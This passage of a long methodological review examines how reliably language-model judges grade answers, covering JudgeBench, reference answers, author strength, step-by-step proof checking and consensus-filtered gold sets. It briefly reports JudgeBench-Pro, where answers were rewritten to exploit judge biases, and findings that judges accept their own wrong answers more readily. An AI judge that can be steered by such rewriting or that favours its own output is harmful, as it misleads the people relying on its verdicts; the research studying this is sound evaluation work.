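| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had not solved than on those it had. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had solved and 0.30 on the rest. For a judge whose verdicts were always consistent, those values would correspond to choosing the right answer 89% and 65% of the time. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, agreed fairly well with the experts on questions it had solved, but no better than chance on the rest.

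Using its own answer as the reference helped every judge on the questions it had solved. On the questions it had not solved, that answer was wrong, and agreement fell slightly or stayed the same. GPT-4o's drop from 0.30 to 0.16 is not much larger than the margins of error (about ±0.09). Still, having a judge write its own answer first, as is commonly advised, seems to help mainly where the judge was already fairly reliable. This may be why GPT-4o gained only 6 points from it on JudgeBench.

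Agreement on unsolved questions rose sharply for all five judges when they had a human reference. Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, reached 0.63 on the questions it could not solve. This was twice the agreement GPT-4o reached without a reference on the questions that GPT-4o could not solve. The results were similar when judges graded one answer at a time, and a second set of prompts for that task made little difference.

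### Whether missing knowledge is the cause

Comparing solved and unsolved questions does not by itself show why judges fail. Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be harder in general, so wrong answers to them may be more persuasive to any judge.

The study's design also causes some of the gap. The five judges were among the six models whose answers they judged, so a judge that favoured its own answers would do well on questions it had solved, where its answer was correct, and badly on questions it had not. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers.

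The reference experiment gives better evidence about the cause because it keeps the questions and answers the same. Adding a human reference reduced the gap in kappa between solved and unsolved questions from 0.48 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, from 0.40 to 0.01 for Llama, and from 0.75 to 0.16 for Phi-4. A reference could not have helped this much if the answers to unsolved questions had been too subtle or too ambiguous to tell apart. Yi's gap stayed at about 0.2 because Yi was a poor judge even of questions it had solved.

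One objection is that the human graders had used the same references, under instructions to grade as if they were correct. A judge with the human reference might therefore agree with the graders partly because both had the same document, including any mistakes in it. Krumdick and colleagues ran a further test that helps to answer this. They took the questions that GPT-4o had solved and gave the five judges several kinds of reference, including GPT-4o's own answers, which the graders had confirmed as correct. On the questions among these that a judge had failed to solve, its average agreement with the graders was as follows:

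| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| One from a different question | 0.09 |
| A human reference edited to be wrong | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed correct | 0.52 |
| Human | 0.57 |

Judges improved almost as much when given a model's correct answer as when given the graders' own reference, so little of the improvement came from using the same document as the graders. Incorrect text on the same subject did not help. The most natural explanation is that the judges did not know the answer but could compare other answers with it reasonably well once they had it.

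A kappa of 0.57 is still well short of full agreement. Giving a judge a reference answer also requires someone to know the correct answer already, which is normal for gold items but unusual for the target cases. A judge validated with references and then used without them could therefore do much worse than its validation score suggests, even on cases of the same difficulty.

### Newer judges

The models in both experiments are now old, and JudgeBench has become easy for the best newer models. Norman and colleagues measured 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, compared with 81% for the best judge in the original tests. Scores from different teams may not be strictly comparable, because teams can use different prompts and treat contradictions differently. Wizwand's leaderboard, *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, lists DeepSeek-R1 at 80%, whereas Tan and colleagues measured 73% for a model of the same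 name. But a difference of that size would not explain the whole improvement from 81% to 96%.

Rewriting the answers can make the same pairs hard again. *BiasScope* (2026) describes JudgeBench-Pro, in which a language model rewrote JudgeBench answers to exploit known biases of judges. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the new pairs, and the best of five judges was wrong on 20.4%. GPT-4o's error rate is high partly because the set was designed to mislead judges, so it is weak evidence of how judges perform on ordinary hard questions.

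Checking long mathematical solutions is a more natural test. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used Hard2Verify, a gold set of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Each solution has about nine steps, and human annotators marked an average of about four as wrong. Judges had to find the wrong steps. Their score was the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps they flagged and the share of sound steps they did not flag. Random flagging scores at most 50 out of 100 on this measure.

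| Judge | Score on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 69.4 |

Opus flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps, though it accepted about 90% of the correct ones. Finding every wrong step is harder than choosing between two complete answers, so Gemini's 69.5 here can't be compared directly with its 96% on JudgeBench. Still, the two results show that a judge can score almost perfectly on one gold set and miss many errors in a harder task.

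A lack of knowledge may not be the main reason for these misses. Wang and colleagues also combined the findings of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One copy did worse than Opus, Sonnet or Gemini, but the three copies combined beat all of those models, by up to 12 points. The copies all had the same knowledge, so a single copy must have overlooked errors it could have found.

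*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty directly. Its judges assessed sequences of tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. The researchers wrote three versions of each user's request, from clear to vague, all with the same underlying task and correct solution. They measured how closely each judge's marks matched those of a rule-based scorer, averaging the results over the five models that produced the tool calls. Without a reference solution, all six judges, from a small open model to GPT-5.4, had 90% or 91% agreement with the scorer on the clearest requests and 78% to 80% on the vaguest.

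A judge that gave full marks to everything would score as high as the average mark the tool calls deserved, which may be well above the 50% that Verma and colleagues give as the expected score of an independent judge. A score of 78% may therefore be less impressive than it looks beside that 50%. The prompt also told judges to give full marks by default when they had no reference. The judges may therefore have reached similar scores because they all approved most of what they saw, and their scores may have fallen on vague requests because the tool calls contained more errors. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, agreement on the vaguest requests rose by a point or less for the three strongest models' tool calls and by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models', so the default is only part of the explanation. The vague requests may be ambiguous as well as difficult.

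*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was 96.7% accurate overall but only 62% accurate on items the researchers classed as ambiguous. Those items produced 106 of its 121 errors, and more knowledge would not necessarily have helped with them.

### Whether references still help

Newer judges often do better when given the relevant information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges with and without access to the source text behind the answers they were checking. With access, their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were justified, rose from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. Even at the higher scores, the judges missed many errors or raised many false alarms.

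A detailed marking scheme can serve as a kind of reference. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked legal research against such a scheme and agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.715. When the researchers removed four questions on which nearly all the marks were the same, kappa fell only to 0.705. Agreement evidently did not depend on those easy questions, but removing four questions is a much weaker test than measuring agreement only on the questions GPT-5.4 could not have answered.

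On the tool-calling tasks, seeing the correct solution lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the reference too literally, for instance by marking down a valid sequence because its steps were in a different order. But on medium and hard requests, Gemini's agreement was the same when it was given the solution to an unrelated task instead. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because a judge that followed its reference literally should have done far worse with the wrong solution.

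Judges may also disregard a reference that contradicts what they believe. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges asked to grade against such a reference tended to follow their own knowledge instead. Their accuracy returned almost to normal when the researchers replaced the reference with one that matched the judge's belief, so the judges had understood the instructions. A reference might therefore help less when a judge is confidently wrong than when it does not know the answer. The judges in *No Free Labels* did follow human references on questions they had answered wrongly, perhaps because those references came with complete worked solutions.

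Sometimes a judge has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it because of how it was prompted. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a judge failed between 3 and 14 times out of 20 on ten mathematics questions, depending on the prompt. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found a similar effect in much newer models. The judges read explanations of why a system had refused someone's request, where each refusal had more than one reason. An explanation that names only one of the reasons can be true and still be bad advice, because fixing that problem alone will not get the request approved.

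OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave high ratings to 84% of the explanations when asked whether their reasons were correct. These ratings ranked a useful explanation above a useless one only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts mentioned in the explanation would get the request approved, Luna ranked the useful explanation higher 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, improved only from 56% to 67% with the same change of question.

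## Separating the difficulty of the problem from the strength of author and judge

The judges in JudgeBench did poorly on hard questions, but one strong model wrote every answer in the main set. The judges may have erred because the questions were hard or because the wrong answers were polished. Separating these causes requires many authors to answer the same questions and many judges to evaluate the answers.

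In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems and judge one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 test collections and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning from text (901). Each model answered each problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty was the average share of right answers across the 15 models, so a lower score means a harder problem.

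The researchers drew eight of each model's 64 answers to a problem for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. They measured acceptance of correct answers and rejection of wrong ones separately, so that the larger share of wrong answers on hard problems would not distort the results.

### Correct answers to hard problems

Judges accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, in all three subject areas. Their rejection of wrong answers showed no steady trend.

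When the judge rejected a correct answer, it had often started by solving the problem itself. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Two of the six balls then in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved, so the bags end up matching with probability 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5, so it rejected a small model's correct answer of 1/3.

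To find out how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Some of the other rejections may have been reasonable, because an answer counted as correct if its final result matched the key, and a judge that rejected it for faulty reasoning was marked wrong.

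The answer key is disputable in some cases. In one reasoning problem, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The key's answer is "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out a reptilian mammal. The judge treated "no" as the correct answer and rejected the response that matched the key.

Judges' reliance on their own solutions may also explain why they remained good at rejecting wrong answers on hard problems. A judge that has reached a wrong result will reject most other wrong results because they differ from its own. Those verdicts count as correct even though the judge has not found any error.

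That accidental credit shrinks when few answers are possible. Suppose a judge always picks a wrong option and rejects everything else. With three options, it rejects every correct answer and, if the wrong answers are evenly spread, only half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, it rejects eight-ninths of the wrong answers, which raises balanced accuracy to 44%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why judges scored below 50% on the hardest text-reasoning problems, which included three-way questions.

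Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, also accepted more correct answers on easier problems but, unlike the ordinary models, rejected more wrong answers on them as well. Longer reasoning may help a judge find real errors when the problem is easy enough for it. If so, a gold set of easy problems will overstate both rates for a reasoning judge, but mainly the rate of accepting correct answers for an ordinary one.

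### Errors by stronger authors

To compare authors fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured rejection rates only on problems where every author had given at least one wrong answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Nearly every judge showed the same pattern in all three subject areas, though it was milder in the reasoning models.

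Weak authors often make errors that a reader can spot without knowing the answer. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each chosen from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and answered 100%. Zhou and colleagues used a model to look for contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers in 98,782 wrong responses, and found that these faults were less common when the author was stronger.

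Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect. When a strong model disagrees with the key, the key is more likely to be wrong, and a judge that accepts the model's answer is then marked wrong. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to 17%. If the judge rejected 5% of correct answers and still caught 68% of real errors, about four in five of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers.

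A shift in the judge's threshold is a more plausible contributor. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that verifiers accepted more wrong programs from stronger models on three sets of programming tasks. For verifiers that give each program a score, it traced this to the threshold for acceptance. A stronger author's programs can all score higher, right or wrong, so a fixed threshold lets more of the wrong ones through. Raising the threshold would correct for this, but knowing how far to raise it requires programs from the new author that are already labelled as right or wrong.

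The same effect could explain much of the drop for Qwen2.5-72B. In the signal-detection model, a threshold change that cuts rejection of wrong answers from 68% to 17% would also raise acceptance of correct answers, for example from 80% to 99%. Zhou and colleagues did find that acceptance of correct answers rose towards 100% for the strongest authors.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that judges favour answers from better models. Judges read two answers to a mathematics problem and decided whether both, neither or only one was correct. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when only the better model was correct, but was often below 20% when only the weaker model was. These errors did not always mean that judges preferred the wrong answer, since they could also say that both were correct.

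Simple features of wording and grammar predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts in that experiment. Style may have swayed the judges, but it may also correlate with correctness. The bias did little harm to rankings, and the large judges identified the better model overall in every pair. It mattered much more for judging individual answers, because the better model was sometimes wrong.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it wrote the answer itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told who had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each author's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79%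 of its own.

### A gold set can be hard in one way and easy in another

Difficulty therefore has at least two dimensions: how hard the problem is and how hard it is to detect errors in the answers. A team could collect very hard problems, have a small model answer them, and end up with wrong answers that almost any judge can reject.

If a team validates Qwen2.5-72B as a judge on wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge will accept 32 of every 100 at the rates above. If the team then uses the same judge on answers from Qwen3-32B, it will accept 83 of every 100 wrong ones. Validating on harder problems would probably not have exposed this weakness, because the ordinary models did not reject steadily fewer wrong answers as problems got harder. The kinds of case in the case-mix formula therefore need to be defined by author as well as by problem.

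A gold set can also become outdated even if its questions stay the same. If its wrong answers came from last year's models and the judge now evaluates answers from this year's models, the target cases have become harder.

Testing on answers from weak authors can overstate the benefit of an expensive judge. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as filters, keeping only the answers that each judge accepted. GPT-4o's advantage shrank when the answers came from stronger authors, because both judges missed more errors. It also shrank on the easiest and hardest problems, where neither filter improved the results much.

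A judge that catches more of one author's errors than another's will distort comparisons between them. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B answered correctly 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap was only 2.5 points. The smaller gap is welcome for getting good answers from a cheap model but misleading for comparing the two models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that its team tried and rejected three cheaper judges of mathematical proofs because they were either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models.

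Differences in problem difficulty can also make a judge that scores answers look more accurate than it is. On a collection of real software problems, Iyengar found that a verifier gave higher scores to solutions of easier tasks. It ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 79% of the time when the solutions could come from any tasks, but 75% of the time when both were for the same task. Part of its apparent accuracy came from recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help in choosing between two solutions to the same task.

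### When better solvers are better judges

Across all problems, models that solved more were also better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. This relationship changed when Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty. The table gives approximate figures for pairs of judges in mathematics.

| Average solve rate of the problems | Judges compared | Share each judge solved | Balanced accuracy as judges |
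|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 70% and 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly 100% each | 10 points apart |

On medium problems, models that were better at solving also tended to be better at judging, with a correlation above 0.9. A team choosing a judge for such problems could reasonably pick the best solver.

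On the easiest problems, many models got the maximum solving score, so solving ability could no longer explain why some judged better than others. A judge could know the right answer and still miss a subtle mistake in the reasoning it was judging.

On hard problems, better solvers were only slightly better judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging improves only above a threshold, once a model can solve a large enough share of such problems. Their data show the lack of improvement below the threshold but not the improvement above it, since even the best model solved only about 60% of the problems in the hard group. The later jump in JudgeBench scores would fit this idea, because newer models can presumably solve many more of those questions, but it does not test the idea directly.

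### Checking proofs step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the gold set on which even newer judges missed many wrong steps. The set combines hard problems with errors that are hard to detect. Its 80 problems come from ten recent mathematical competitions, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time, wrote the solutions. Nearly four-fifths of the solutions are to open-ended problems such as proofs, which have no short final answer for a judge to compare with its own.

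The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator marked each solution, taking 90 minutes on average, and the marking then went through three rounds of review. Annotators had the official solutions but could accept other valid approaches. They could also use language models as aids, which might have biased some labels towards the models' output.

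A step counted as correct only if it was true and properly justified. Annotators also marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic was sound. By these rules, 1,080 of the 1,860 steps were correct and 780 were wrong.

The last column of the table gives the separation d from the signal-detection model, calculated from the other two columns. It measures how well a judge tells correct steps from wrong ones, regardless of how lenient the judge is.

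| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Separation d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 2.0 |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 62% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 0.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 caught far fewer wrong steps than o3, mostly because it was more lenient. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B were lenient too, but they were much worse at telling good steps from bad.

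Unlike the judges that rejected correct answers to hard problems, the weak judges accepted flawed proofs. The difference in format probably explains this. A judge that gets a hard calculation wrong has a number that contradicts the correct one, but a judge that cannot follow a proof may have nothing to compare it with. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro established an equality at a single point and then stated it in general. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

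The difficulty of catching errors also depended on the author here, but an author's solving ability is only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch. Claude was the weakest author, with four fully correct solutions out of 72, and GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught its errors most easily. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini.

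Gold sets often differ in both the difficulty of their problems and the strength of their authors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to check reasoning steps, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error in an older set called ProcessBench, and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. ProcessBench has easier problems and weaker authors, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed to the drop.

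### Whether checking is easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying two numbers is enough to test a claimed factorisation, but finding the factors of a large number can be extremely hard. If most reasoning were like this, a judge could be much weaker than the author whose work it checks.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They see this as a hopeful sign that judges may not need to be as powerful as the best authors.

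However, a judge can easily beat the author in this comparison. A judge that accepts every step gets the correct ones right, so its score equals the author's share of correct steps. A judge scores higher than the author if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. In Hard2Verify, 58% of the steps were correct, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 61% of all steps correctly even though it missed 90% of the wrong ones.

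GPT-5's verdicts on whole solutions are stronger evidence that a model can check hard proofs well. It accepted 86% of the solutions that were correct throughout and rejected 94% of the others.

The scoring rules also help explain why models solved and judged about equally well in JudgeBench. JudgeBench gave no credit for inconsistent verdicts, and style offered few clues about which response in a pair was correct. Many of its questions also had a single final answer, so the surest way to check a response was to solve the question. In Hard2Verify, a judge could earn credit for each step separately and match the author's score by approving everything. The two results are compatible, and neither puts solving and checking on a common scale.

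Checking may offer less of an advantage on questions of fact, where a judge that does not know the fact has little to work with. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap between checking and answering when Qwen-2 models were tested on a set of factual questions. The paper argues that a gap does exist for facts, and that its size and direction depend on the kind of task.

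### Proof grading by models from 2026

More recent work on proofs gives some support to the idea that a judge can be weaker than the author. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on human-graded olympiad-level proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the large models, but their rate of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

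Many of these mistakes occurred because the judge either repeated the flawed argument and approved it, or filled in a missing argument itself without penalising the gap. A judge could make the second kind of mistake because it is capable enough to repair the proof.

Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. At least one of 12 prompts led it to the right error in 137 proofs, while the strictest prompt alone did so in 108. The search had used these same proofs, so the model would probably find fewer errors in new ones. The prompts also led it to reject as many as 37% of correct proofs. But a vote among a revised set of prompts raised small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, so some of their failures came from how they read the proof rather than from a lack of mathematical ability.

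*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models as both authors and judges of more advanced proofs. The models wrote proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and a specially trained judge scored these proofs. The models also judged 888 proofs that mathematicians had labelled. The last column counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation agreed well enough with the mathematicians'.

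| Model | Proving, undergraduate | Proving, doctoral | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
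| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Opus was the second-best author of undergraduate proofs, yet it rejected slightly fewer invalid proofs than gpt-oss-120b, one of the weakest authors. Across all 11 models, the correlation between undergraduate proving scores and balanced accuracy as a judge is only about 0.45.

Much of the difference between these judges is leniency. The separation d is about 1.5 for Opus and 1.4 for both GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. A model that could prove a fifth of the undergraduate problems therefore told valid proofs from invalid ones about as well as a model that could prove nearly two-thirds. GPT-5.5's advantage is clearer in the explanations. It gave a sound reason for rejecting 55% of the invalid proofs, compared with 32% for gpt-oss-120b.

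Kong and colleagues chose proofs that had made another model give inconsistent verdicts, so these rates are probably lower than they would be on a random sample. Every model was worse at proving doctoral problems than undergraduate ones, by 17.2 points on average. The main results do not separate judging scores by level, so they do not show whether those scores fall as steeply.

Holding the problems fixed makes it easier to see the effect of the errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made two sets of 48 solutions to the same six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People planted the errors in one set, and Claude Opus 4.6 planted them in the other. Models graded each solution from 0 to 7, and the researchers measured agreement using a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

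Agreement was 0.07 lower on average for the errors people had planted. The problems were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, though differences in the labels might. People graded the solutions in the human-made set, while the other set used the grades Opus had been aiming for. On the human-made set, two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 when given an official solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

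## Consensus filtering and the loss of ambiguous items

People building a gold set usually have several annotators label each item independently, and put the labels they agree on into the answer key. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), describe what language researchers did with items the annotators disagreed on. Some asked an expert to decide, some had the annotators discuss the item, some took the majority label, and some removed the item from the test data. Many papers did not make clear which method they used. If kappa for the whole collection was below about 0.67, researchers tended to discard all of it.

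Consensus filtering keeps in a gold set only the items on which annotators agree, and how much it removes depends on how much agreement the builders require. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, the three graders were unanimous on 54% of the answers, so requiring unanimity would have removed 46%. The team also kept answers with a single dissenter and therefore dropped only 14%. This filter removed 16% of the answers to finance questions but only 5% of the answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, even though the analysts had written the finance questions to have unambiguous answers.

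Researchers can also choose a task that produces little disagreement in the first place. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used 400 trivia questions with short reference answers to separate judges' faults from ambiguity in the task. In a trial on 1,200 answers, three people matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Their score on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.96, and the best judge's was 0.08 lower.

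About half of that gap may arise because each person was compared with a majority they had helped to form, whereas Thakur and colleagues compared the judges with a single person. When three raters split over two possible verdicts, exactly one dissents, so a 98.5% match with the majority means a pair of raters agreed about 97% of the time. That corresponds to a pi of about 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the best judge.

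A set filtered for agreement can still be hard. GPQA is a collection of graduate-level science questions, and its Diamond subset consists, broadly, of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. This suggests that the questions are hard but have clear answers. However, the subset leaves out most questions that one of the experts got wrong, and those probably include some of the hardest sound questions as well as faulty ones.

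### What the dropped items can hide

Suppose that the builders keep a share k of the items and that an evaluator's accuracy on these is A. Its accuracy over all the items also depends on D, its accuracy on the dropped ones, which nobody has measured:

overall accuracy = k × A + (1 − k) × D

If the builders keep 86% of the items and a judge is right on 90% of those, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 77.4%, if it is wrong on every dropped item, to 91.4%, if it is right on all of them. This range is always as wide as the share of items dropped, so a larger gold set built the same way would not narrow it.

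The judge will probably do worse on the dropped items if the same items are hard for both the judge and the annotators. Suppose that 80% of items are easy and 20% are hard. Each of three annotators is right on 98% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, while the judge is right on 95% and 50%. If their errors are otherwise independent and the builders keep only unanimous items, they will keep 94% of the easy items and 32% of the hard ones. The judge will be right on 91.5% of the kept items and 62% of the dropped ones, compared with 86% of all items.

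Accuracy on the dropped items could be much lower than 62%. In the earlier example, a judge that guessed on all of them would be 84.4% accurate overall if there were two possible verdicts, and 80.2% if there were five. The judge would do worse than guessing if whatever misled the annotators also misled it. In an extreme case, if its accuracy on the dropped items were only 2.1%, like that of Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest science answers in SciEntsBank, its overall accuracy would be 77.7%, almost the bottom of the range.

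Filtering also changes the mix of categories. If the breast pathology panel had kept only the slides on which its first readings agreed, it would have lost roughly half of the atypia slides and very few of the invasive cancers. In the antibody study, dropping borderline samples raised the sensitivity of every test.

### Hard items that pass the filter

Annotators who are guessing will sometimes guess alike, so some hard items remain in the gold set. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate how many with a simple model. All annotators agree on easy items, and on hard ones each tosses a coin. If p is the chance that the tosses all match, then d disputed items imply that about

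d × p / (1 − p)

further hard items are hidden among the agreed ones.

If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and both categories are equally common, kappa is 0.8, which most researchers would consider good. But p is 0.5, so the 100 disputed items imply that about 100 similar items are hidden among the 900 agreed ones, or 11% of the agreed set. Allowing for chance, the 95% upper limit is 125 items, or 13.8%. We could be 95% confident that such items make up at most 5% of the agreed set only if the annotators disagreed on no more than 33 of the 1,000.

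Adding annotators helps because their guesses are less likely to all match. A third annotator would reduce the upper limit from 13.8% to 7.7%. With five annotators, the limit can be as low as 5% even if kappa is only 0.64, a level that might lead researchers to discard the whole collection. In this model, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy, not the share of agreed labels that are sound.

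The hidden items can make a judge look worse than it is. In the example with two annotators, a judge that was right on all 800 easy items would match about half of the 100 random labels and score about 94.4%. Two equally good judges can also get different scores by chance on the random labels. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use a cautious method and the upper limit of 125 hidden items to calculate that chance could explain a difference of up to 35 correct answers out of 900. A normal approximation lowers that figure to 16.

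Annotators may also share a leaning on hard items rather than guess at random. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) cites evidence that differences between annotators come partly from their preferences for certain categories. Suppose that two annotators each independently choose "correct" on 80% of hard items. They will then agree on 68% of those items, so 100 disputes would imply about 210 hard items hidden among the 900 agreed ones. About 94% of the hidden items would be labeled "correct", and a judge that accepted everything would match all of those labels without any insight into the items. A shared preference can therefore raise a bad judge's score, while random guessing by annotators lowers a good judge's score, and filtering for agreement leaves unsound labels in the set in both cases.

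### Disagreement that more raters do not settle

If disagreement came only from guesswork or carelessness, many people's ratings would scatter around a single typical opinion. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), using pairs of sentences from five collections. They asked 50 people to mark on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

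For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the flexible model fitted a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the held-back ratings better, so most of the extra clusters were not sampling noise. Raters split, for example, over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully. A majority label for such a pair would record the larger group's opinion, and adding raters would only measure the split more precisely.

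In a separate experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, raters disagreed more when they had more context. They saw a pair of words, the same words in sentences, or the sentences with a full paragraph of context, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. A measure of separate clusters in the ratings, which fatigue should affect less, also rose between words and sentences but did not change further with the paragraph.

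The new ratings also show that a single label can change when different people rate the same pair. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the ratings into categories, the majority matched the original label on between 65% and 79% of pairs, depending on the collection. Part of the mismatch must come from the conversion, but a judge's score could still depend heavily on which group of people provided the reference labels.

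### Claims that judges match people

Some researchers keep the disputed items and use a median or average rating as the key. They often compare how closely the judge matches this key with how closely the raters match one another, and conclude that the judge is as good as a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three such evaluations from software engineering. It sorted the items by how far the raters had disagreed, as Elangovan and colleagues (2025) had recommended, and added a fairer human comparison.

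One of the collections consists of 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described what had changed, and again on how well it explained why. The answer key was the median of the six ratings. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the last column, He and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five.

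| Criterion and spread of the six ratings | Share of messages | GPT-4 and the key | Raters with one another | One rater and the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed: all messages | 100% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Identical | 8.5% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
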